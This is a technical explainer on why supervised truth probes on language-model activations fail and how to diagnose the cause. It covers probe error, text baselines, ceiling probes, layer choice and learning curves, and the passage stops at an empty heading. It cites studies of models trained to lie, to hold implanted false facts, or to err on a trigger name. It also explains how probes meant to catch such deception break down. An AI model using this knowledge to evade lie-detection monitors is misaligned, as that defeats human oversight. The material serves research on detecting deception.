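# Why supervised probes fail to recover a language model's representation of truth, and how to diagnose the cause

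## What a truth probe is and the ways it can fail

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. To build one, researchers run statements labelled true or false through the model, record the numbers, and fit the classifier to predict the labels, without changing the model. They use probes to find out what a model represents as true when they can't rely on its written output.

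Some of these probes never score well. Others score well on statements like those in their training data but badly on others. A low score alone doesn't show the cause. There may be too few labels, the classifier may be too simple, training may have ended at a poor solution, or the model may never have represented the fact.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the", where the vector for "plays" can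 draw on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for".

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, each with 4,096 numbers. A probe usually uses one activation from the last token, because only that token's activations can contain information from the whole sentence.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this choice. They gave a model two prompts that differed in one word: one said that Toronto is in Canada, the other that Chicago is. They then copied activations one at a time from the true prompt into the false one. Copying pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE" for three groups of activations: those over the city name, those over the sentence's last word and full stop, and those that directly produce the answer. They then looked for truth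 in the group at the end of the sentence.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model trained to predict text would represent truth because doing so helps it predict the next words. For example, "The Earth orbits the sun" is likely to be followed by a remark about other planets, while "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by one about old misconceptions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model, using training data in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which lowered its prediction loss.

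### The logistic-regression probe

The standard supervised probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, $h = (0.5, -1, 2)$, and the probe has weights $w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.3)$ and bias $b = -0.1$. The sum is $0.6 - 0.4 + 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.7$, and $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.67$. The probe gives the statement a 67% chance of being true.

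Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the average loss over the labelled statements, where $y$ is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

$$L = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

The loss on this example is $-\ln 0.67 \approx 0.40$ if the label is "true" and about 1.10 if it is "false". One step of gradient descent on the "true" label, with a step size of 0.5, moves the weights to roughly $(1.28, 0.23, 0.63)$ and $b$ to $0.07$. The probe then gives the same activation a score of 0.85. Most implementations also add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

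When true and false statements separate along $w$, researchers call $w$ a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark find one with less compute, using no optimisation, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

### AUROC and contrast pairs

Converting a probe's scores into true or false labels requires a threshold, and a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit the next. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe that scores every statement in a balanced dataset above 0.5 has an accuracy of 50%, even if it scores every true statement higher than every false one. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures only ranking. It is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false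 pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, or about 0.17 in this example.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the AUROC is near 0, the probe ranks nearly every false item above nearly every true one, and flipping its sign would make it nearly perfect. Something in the activation therefore still tracks truth, but you need some labels from the new data to know that the sign should be flipped.

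A contrast pair is two versions of one item, exactly one of which is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. Both copies have the same topic and phrasing, so comparing them cancels these out. The answer word still differs, so to suppress its effect they subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" copies and the average "No" activation from the "No" copies. A supervised probe can take both activations of a pair as input. Pairs also allow training without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) does this by rewarding a probe for consistent and confident scores on each pair.

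### What the probes are for, and why labels are a weak point

Training can lead language models to output falsehoods. For example, Burns and colleagues note that a model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model that people reward for convincing answers may produce errors they cannot detect. They argue that larger models will not solve this, because the problem is the training objective and not the model's ability. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the case that worries safety researchers most, in which a model is more capable than the people checking it and its output may be misleading. If a probe tracked truth regardless of the output, those people would not have to rely on the output.

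Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The paper tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 13 models trained to assert the opposite of what they believe, and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. When a prompt told the model to lie, the probes had performed better on more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models.

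Supervised probes can fail partly because they learn to predict labels, which record what people judge to be true. If a model represents a small town as being in the wrong country, a probe that accurately reports this will be marked wrong against the label. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, which compares eight probing methods on 18 datasets, describes how supervised data pushes probes towards what humans would label correct and away from what the model represents.

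Researchers mostly respond by using statements too simple to dispute, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". This keeps the labels accurate, but truth coincides with many other properties on such statements. Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that would fit their training data just as well as truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true and can be easily verified online" and "true and contains no negation". Marks and Tegmark also concede that truth can't be distinguished from "commonly believed" on their simple statements.

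A probe can also fail because the questions it is trained on differ from the questions it is used on. People can reliably label easy questions on which the model's output is honest, but the probe has to work on hard questions where the output may not be honest. Mallen and colleagues treat these as two separate shifts, from easy to hard and from truthful to untruthful, and a useful probe has to generalize across both.

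### Early results

Burns and colleagues started this line of work in December 2022 with CCS, a method that needs no labels. It averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Azaria and Mitchell followed with a supervised probe, a small neural network trained on 6,084 statements about six topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They always tested it on a topic absent from training, and its accuracy averaged 71% to 83% depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt both methods on a larger model. The supervised probe reached 81% to 83% on scientific facts, but when they inserted "not" into those facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is below chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only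 to 53% to 60%. Their CCS probes reached a low loss, usually by detecting which sentences contained a negation, but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner datasets, on which probes transferred much better, especially in larger models.

### Two kinds of failure

A probe's accuracy can level off too low even on the kind of data it was trained on. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes with up to a million labels on pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. After a million labels, probe error on truth was 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (half a billion parameters) and 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). The test statements came from the same source as the training statements, so a difference between training and test data doesn't explain the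 remaining error.

A probe can also succeed on the kind of data it was trained on but fail on other kinds. The clearest demonstration is a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). The prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials and tested it on rival trials, using a model that by then lied to the rival every time. The probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the activations still contained the bit. The result is limited because these probes had about twice as many training examples and the model could copy the bit from the prompt.

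Inversion can happen even when the model is not deceptive. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were near perfect on the affirmative sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. The inversion disappeared in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a milder case. Probes scored above 0.95 on every dataset they were trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth tasks.

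Some probes do transfer well to new datasets, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, 36% of the probes from middle and late layers recovered more than 80% of the accuracy that training directly on the new dataset would give.

### Four sources of error

These two failures call for different repairs, and some bookkeeping makes clear why. Write $P$ for the kind of data a probe trains on and $Q$ for the kind where someone wants to use it, with $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ for the average loss of a function $f$ on each. Let $f^*$ be the best possible function of the activation on $P$, $f_F$ the best one the probe's architecture $F$ can express, $f_n$ the one with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f$ the one that training actually returned. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess loss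 into three parts, averaged over possible training sets:

$$R_P(\tilde f) - R_P(f^*) = \underbrace{R_P(f_F) - R_P(f^*)}_{E_{\text{app}}} + \underbrace{R_P(f_n) - R_P(f_F)}_{E_{\text{est}}} + \underbrace{R_P(\tilde f) - R_P(f_n)}_{E_{\text{opt}}}$$

The approximation error $E_{\text{app}}$ comes from too little capacity, as when a probe can only draw a straight boundary but a curved one is needed. The estimation error $E_{\text{est}}$ comes from having too few labels, and the optimisation error $E_{\text{opt}}$ comes from ending training too early. A richer architecture reduces the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, since more functions can fit a small sample by chance.

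Every term in that formula refers to $P$. Nothing in it bears on negated sentences if the training set had none. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe what is missing: a training procedure is underspecified when it could return many functions that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind and differ elsewhere. Let $F_\varepsilon$ be the set of functions in $F$ whose loss on $P$ is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the trained probe's loss or below it. The fourth gap is then

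$$E_{\text{amb}} = R_Q(\tilde f) - \min_{g \in F_\varepsilon} R_Q(g)$$

This is the price of having landed on the wrong member of a set that the training data cannot tell apart. The full account of a probe's loss on new data is

$$R_Q(\tilde f) = R_P(f^*) + E_{\text{app}} + E_{\text{est}} + E_{\text{opt}} + E_{\text{amb}} + S$$

where $S = \min_{g \in F_\varepsilon} R_Q(g) - R_P(\tilde f)$ is the change in loss that remains even with the luckiest choice from the set.

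A toy case shows how the first three errors can vanish while the fourth is large. Suppose an activation has two components. The first is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The second is $+3$ if the statement is what most people would expect and $-3$ if not. In the training data, every true statement is also the expected one. The weights $(3, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.3, 0.9)$ then give identical scores on every training example, $+3$ or $-3$, and an identical loss of 0.05. Scaling up any of these weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The architecture is expressive enough, more labels of this kind would change nothing, and the optimiser has worked.

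On new statements where the truth is always the unexpected answer, the weights $(3, 0)$ still score an AUROC of 1, but the other two sets of weights score 0. A penalty on large weights selects $(0.3, 0.9)$ because it has the smallest sum of squares. Its loss on the new statements is 2.49, compared with 0.05 for the right choice, $(3, 0)$.

Retraining the probe would not expose the problem. D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by retraining with different random seeds and checking whether the results vary on new data, which works for large neural networks. But a logistic regression with a weight penalty has a single optimum, so every run returns the same probe. Jayabahu points out, in discussing the secret-bit game, that a solution can be unique even when its meaning is undetermined.

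The obvious remedy is to add labelled data on which the functions in $F_\varepsilon$ disagree. When those labels are hard to get, consistency constraints can also shrink $F_\varepsilon$ by excluding functions that fit the existing labels but violate logic. For example, a probe that tracks "true and contains no negation" is perfect on affirmative sentences, but it scores both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia" low, though the two probabilities should sum to one. The constraint rejects this probe without labels for either sentence. It does not exclude functions that handle negation consistently but track something other than truth.

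### What no change to the probe can mend

A better probe cannot reduce the remaining terms, $R_P(f^*)$ and $S$, and missing information is the main reason for either to be large. The model may never have computed the fact, or may not have computed it yet at the layer being probed. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements becomes readable much later in the network than the truth of simple geographical ones. A change in the data can also reduce the information available. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small models on a statistical task where the best achievable score can be calculated exactly. On new data, that best score (the share of variance explained) fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the fall in the probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40 does not necessarily mean that the representation was damaged.

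Wrong labels are the other cause, and they distort both the probe's training and its evaluation. Suppose 10% of the labels in a balanced test set are flipped at random. A probe that ranked every statement perfectly would then show an AUROC of 0.90, and its error of 0.10 would look like an error floor. Systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes among its scientific facts the claim that humans have five senses, which is debatable at best. If enough labels mark popular misconceptions as true, a probe for what most people believe achieves a lower loss than a probe for truth, and adding more labels from the same source favors it further.

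## Confirming the failure and checking that the information is there

A probe can't recover information that the activations lack, so it makes sense to look for the information before changing the probe. It also makes sense to check the score. If the wording of the statements predicts their labels, an accuracy of 0.99 may not be evidence that the probe found a representation of truth. An AUROC of 0.58 may be the right result if the model never computed whether the statements were true.

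### What the wording alone predicts

A surface-text baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but given only the text. The usual version counts the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in each statement, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and fits a logistic regression to the result. Its only information about the world comes from its training statements. If it scores as high as the probe, the probe's score doesn't show that the model represents truth.

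Garg computed this baseline for Marks and Tegmark's datasets. On most of them it was close to chance, with an accuracy of 0.46 on statements that place a city in a country. It reached 0.99 on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". These can be classified without comparing the two numbers, because a statement with a large first number or a small second one is usually true. A near-perfect probe on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

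Transfer between datasets is a better test, since cues from one dataset often mean nothing in the next. Garg trained the text classifier on one dataset, tested it on another, and set the result beside the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark had published for probes on two sizes of Llama-2:

| Training data → test data | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" → Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
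| Cities, plain and negated → negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities → negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows the wording is useless and the probes are nearly perfect. Garg expresses this as the share of the available headroom that the probe recovers, taking 1 as the best possible score:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

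In the last row, a large first number makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false, so the text classifier gets every test statement wrong. The 13B probe gets 93% of them wrong, as you would expect if it had learned the sizes of the numbers and not the truth of the comparison. The 70B probe scores 0.55, so it matches neither the text cue nor the truth. Headroom means little when the baseline is far below chance, so Garg compares the raw scores then.

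The 0.35 in the third row is partly due to the choice of text classifier, a decision-tree model that had memorised pairs of cities and countries. The negated dataset repeats every pair with the opposite label. A linear text classifier scored 0.47 on the same test, and a better one might score higher, so it is worth trying several. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds features such as question length, capitalised words and the presence of a year. It counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both the strongest text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

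Truthfulness benchmarks contain similar cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tracks several in pairs of true and false answers, including word count, hedging, the number of negations and whether the answer opens with a negation. It also builds a set of pairs with the surface cues flipped. Such cues can account for most of a probe's high score. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes that detected sycophantic responses from Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

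The risk is greatest when a probe judges answers the model wrote itself. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a four-billion-parameter model that wrote conclusions to logical arguments. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which a reader could spot without looking inside the model.

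Word counts miss subtler cues, such as whether a sentence sounds plausible. To measure these, Villuri and colleagues gave a model conclusions to check but removed the premises, so the input didn't determine whether the conclusions followed. Probes still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, probes scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This second comparison is much stronger evidence that the model checks the logic.

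If a probe does no better than the text baseline, it may be reading only the wording, or it may be reading truth as well. Finding out which requires statements whose wording gives no clue to whether they are true.

### Random probes and the model's own answer

An AUROC of 0.5 can also be too low a baseline. CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so researchers flip the probe's sign if it scores below chance on labelled data. Mallen and colleagues cite a finding by Fabien Roger that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC on contrast pairs through this step alone. Suppose three random probes have AUROCs of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70. Their average is 0.45, but flipping the first two raises it to 0.68. Contrast pairs probably make high-scoring random directions more common, because subtracting the shared topic leaves the answer as one of the main differences.

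Mallen and colleagues compared their probes with ten million random ones. A trained probe that only matches the better random probes has gained little from training.

Comparing the probe with the model's own answers is also useful. If asking the model works better than the probe, the information is there and the probe is missing it. But a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure because it doesn't show how strongly the model favors that answer. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. The logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO", called the margin, shows how strongly the model favors one answer over the other.

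Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. In half the cases, they had changed the conclusion so that it did not follow. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its margin ranked the valid conclusions above the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. The margin was positive on every trial, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy to 81%.

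The probe improved on the margin by 0.076, and by only 0.008 on the 8-billion-parameter version of the model. Its gain over the answers alone is larger, which makes it seem to have uncovered a great deal of hidden knowledge.

The model computes the margin by rescaling the last layer's activation and multiplying it by a fixed set of weights, so the margin is itself a linear probe. If it ranks statements better than a linear probe trained on the same activation, training has failed to find a better linear probe that exists.

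A poor margin proves much less. When Villuri and colleagues told the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but matched them to the wrong letters. A model that has learned to give false answers could also have a misleading margin.

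### Ceiling probes

When a probe fails to transfer, the new activations may still contain the information, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cautions. In one of its tests, probes read a signal that the experimenters had injected into networks with random weights. The probes were 20.6% to 28.9% accurate on fresh text with numbered sentences, and 11.1% to 12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the text and shifted every token's position, which may be enough to make a probe fail if it has learned to rely on position.

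A ceiling probe tests directly whether the information is there. It is trained on labelled examples of the target data and scored on held-out examples of the same kind. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count how many of two cities are in a given country, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and tested it on statements about five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the first probe had missed information that a linear probe could read.

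The held-out examples have to differ enough from the training examples. If the same city appears in both, the ceiling probe may score well by memorizing it. To avoid this, Villuri and colleagues trained on 29 logical structures, tested on a thirtieth, and repeated the process until each structure had been used as the test.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* divides a transferred probe's accuracy by the ceiling, which is the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. This ratio doesn't subtract what guessing would achieve, so it is informative only when the ceiling is high. If the ceiling were 60%, a probe that guessed with 50% accuracy would "recover" 83% of it.

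A successful ceiling probe shows that the target activations contain something that predicts the labels. That may not be truth, because the ceiling probe can learn surface cues just as the original probe could, so it needs its own text baseline. Its success also doesn't show that the original training data could have singled out the right direction, or that a single direction works for both kinds of data. Training one probe on many kinds of data at once tests whether a single direction works.

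An unsuccessful ceiling probe is harder to interpret. Villuri and colleagues tested whether a model could classify an ant's stated final position as correct or incorrect after a series of moves on a grid. The false positions were the true endpoints of other trials, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. With four to six moves, they fell to 0.538 and 0.581. The simplest explanation is that the model fails to track the ant's position on longer paths, since both measures fell with more moves and the probe had 1,600 trials to learn from.

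Without that evidence, a low ceiling could also come from too few labels, too simple a probe, or probing the wrong token. Poulis and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.59 when they trained and tested a probe on sums with three operations, using a prompt that asked whether the sum was correct. They acknowledge that the model may encode the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read, or spread it over several tokens. They also didn't check whether the model could do the sums.

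### Choosing the layer

A probe can score equally well on one type of statement at many layers but work on other types at only some of those layers. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but their predictions on negated statements were inverted up to layer 10.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Suppose the activation has two components, $g\,t$ and $p\,s\,t$. The first tracks truth however the sentence is worded. The second tracks truth in affirmative statements and its opposite in negated ones. On affirmative statements the activation is $t\,(g, p)$, so subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives a probe with weights proportional to $(g, p)$.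 Its scores are then proportional to

$$t\,(g^2 + p^2) \ \text{on affirmative statements}, \qquad t\,(g^2 - p^2) \ \text{on negated ones.}$$

The probe is always right on affirmative statements, but it reverses the labels of negated ones whenever $p^2 > g^2$. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each component explained. At layer 7, the component that flips with negation explained about 0.38 and the general component about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers the general component dominated.

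Mallen and colleagues found that probes on very late layers sometimes follow what the model is about to output, even when the output is false. They recommend using the earliest layer whose advantage over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on the same kind of data the probe was trained on. If the best layer scores 0.95 and chance is 0.5, the cut-off is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.45 \approx 0.93$. The rule worked for their models, but on the city statements it would select layer 4 or earlier, where the probe's predictions are reversed on negated statements.

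The middle of the network is a sensible place to start. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaked there for every model and dataset it tested. But the best layer depends on the task. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes for one-operation sums reached only about 0.65 at layer 12 but worked well at layer 25.

The safest approach is to train probes at every layer and compare them on a small labelled sample of the target data. The final score should come from different examples, because the best of 32 layers will score well partly by luck. Prompts should be compared in the same way. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the average AUROC of probes trained on one-operation sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0 on simple factual statements.

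### Whether this model represents the facts

Sometimes the probe is fine and the model is too weak. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. The facts were identical, so only the wording changed. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

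| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. On this view, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negation because of the model they studied, not the probing method. Bao and colleagues also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. So the probes could not have worked out the answers by themselves from whatever text features a random network passes on.

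The trend is real but probably less tidy than the table suggests. Even an AUROC barely above 0.5 counts as a success, and the choice of layer may also matter. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general component only about as strong as the one that flips with negation. Some of the failed probes might have succeeded at a deeper layer. Marks and Tegmark's probes also transferred better in larger models, but there are exceptions. In the published results that Garg re-examined, the probe trained on plain city statements did worse on negated ones in the 70B model (0.37) than in the 13B model (0.75).

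A practical test is to run the same data and code on a larger model from the same family. If the probe works on the larger model but not on the smaller one, the smaller model is the most likely cause of the failure. A useful second check is to ask the smaller model the questions directly, since a model that answers them correctly must have the information somewhere.

### Positive controls

All of these checks depend on the code working, and the easiest way to test it is to repeat a published result. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt a known deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B before probing Chinese models for facts that they censor. The rebuilt probe's AUROC of 0.963 matched the original.

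A more demanding control uses a model that you have trained to contain specific knowledge. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues made 96 such models, which they called "quirky", by fine-tuning eight open language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so "23 + 45 = 78" counted as true.

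They trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. A probe for truth should keep giving the correct answer, while a probe for the model's output should switch to Bob's error. They scored each probe by how much it recovered of the AUROC gap between a floor (a probe trained to predict Bob's answers) and a ceiling (one trained to predict the correct answers on Alice prompts). The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of this gap, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training ones. In the harder test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79.

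Missing information did not cause the remaining shortfall. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob prompts, and it scored 0.862 on the hard questions, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice prompts.

The measure becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. On the capital cities dataset they were 0.89 and 0.93, and ordinary logistic regression recovered −93% of the gap even though its AUROC must have been about 0.85, so it is better to report the raw scores as well.

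Quirky models are still used, for example as a benchmark in *MechELK* (2026), but other models with known content now exist. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models to accept false facts and then checked whether truth probes would score those facts as true. The probes mostly did so on multiple-choice questions. The effect was weaker on chat transcripts, and there the probes also gave high scores to the false facts in the original model, which had never learned them. This is probably because the probes worked poorly on chats. Without the original model for comparison, the chat scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the trained models believed the false facts.

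Passing a control like this shows that the method can work, but not that it will work on another model. Quirky models are a fairly easy case because most of them were made with LoRA, a technique that changes a model only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the share of the gap that ordinary logistic regression recovered on the hardest test fell from 68% to 63%. Cooney's 13 models, on which probes did much worse, are a harder and more recent control.

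### When to stop and when to go on

| Check | Stop if | Go on if |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | The code fails on a model with known content. Look for a bug. | It passes. |
| Text baseline and random probes | Either matches the ceiling probe. Find better test data. | The ceiling probe clearly beats both. |
| Layer sweep | Another layer works on new examples of the target data. Use it. | The probe fails at every layer. |
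| Ceiling probe and the model's own answers | Both stay near chance, and the same code and data work on a more capable model. This model probably lacks the information. | Either succeeds, or the more capable model fails too. |

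## Adding labels and reading the learning curve

A probe trained on too few labels may miss information that a ceiling probe shows is in the activations. One way to test for this is to train the same probe on larger and larger sets of labels and plot its error against the number of labels. If the error is still falling at the largest set, more labels will probably help. If it has levelled off above the error you can accept, more labels of the same kind probably won't.

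### Running the test

The number of labels should grow by a constant factor at each step, because the first hundred labels change a probe far more than a hundred added to ten thousand. Wu and Wei used ten label counts from 32 to a million, each about three times the one before. At each count, they trained three probes on different random draws of the training data and scored them on the same 36,000 test examples.

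The model, the type of probe and the test set stay fixed, but some training settings have to change with the amount of data. A weight penalty that keeps a probe from overfitting 100 labels may be too strong for 100,000, and the curve would flatten too early. Wu and Wei chose the penalty and the layer again for every draw when training the simpler of their two probes.

Random variation between draws of the training data can hide a small gain or look like one. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, calls a curve saturated when no further doubling of the data raises AUROC by more than 0.01. Even with eight draws at each size, the standard error of a gain was 0.005 to 0.01, so the saturation point could be off by a full doubling. With only two or three draws, one doubling without a gain is weak evidence that the curve has saturated.

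It helps to plot the error (1 − AUROC) on a log scale, where every halving of the error appears as a step of the same size. When AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 0.975, the error halves twice. On an ordinary AUROC axis the second step looks half as big as the first, so the curve seems to be levelling off.

A learning curve also can't show much about the effect of labels if it starts near the top. Wu and Wei compared 14 public safety datasets and found that a probe with 32 labels already reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on half of them. A cue in the wording is a likely reason, since a classifier given only the words reached at least 0.70 on every dataset.

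### Measures that summarise the curve

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares four ways to reduce a learning curve to one number. Let $L(i)$ be a probe's average loss on new data after training on $i$ labels, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest loss you would accept.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{loss at } n &= L(n) \\
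\text{description length} &= \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(i) \\
\text{sample complexity} &= \min\{\,n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\,\} \\
\text{surplus description length} &= \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The name "description length" comes from data compression. Suppose you send labels one at a time to someone who already has the activations. Both of you keep training the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the better it predicts the next label, the fewer bits that label takes to send. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send all $n$ labels. The surplus version counts only the bits above $\varepsilon$ for each label.

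A made-up example shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Probe A reads a noisy copy of the label, so its loss stays at 0.3 however many labels are added. Probe B has a loss of 0.7 up to 100 labels and 0.1 after that.

| Measure | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 100 labels | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Loss at 1,000 labels | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Description length at 100 labels | 30 | 70 |
| Description length at 1,000 labels | 300 | 160 |
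| Sample complexity at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | never reached | 101 |
| Surplus description length at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | unlimited | 50 |

The first two measures favor A with 100 labels and B with 1,000. At 200 labels they conflict, because B has the lower loss but A has the shorter description length (60, compared with 80 for B). The last two measures don't depend on how many labels you happen to have. If you stopped at 100, you could report only that the sample complexity of both probes is more than 100.

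These reversals also happen with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained probes to identify parts of speech from three layers of ELMo, an early language model. The lowest layer ranked first by description length with 461 examples but last with 474,838. The middle layer needed about 238,000 examples to reach a loss of 0.1, and the lowest never reached it.

If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is below the lowest loss any probe could reach, the sample complexity is infinite for every probe. The intended use of a truth probe should determine $\varepsilon$, and the ceiling probe gives a rough idea of whether that tolerance is achievable.

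### The scaling laws for probes

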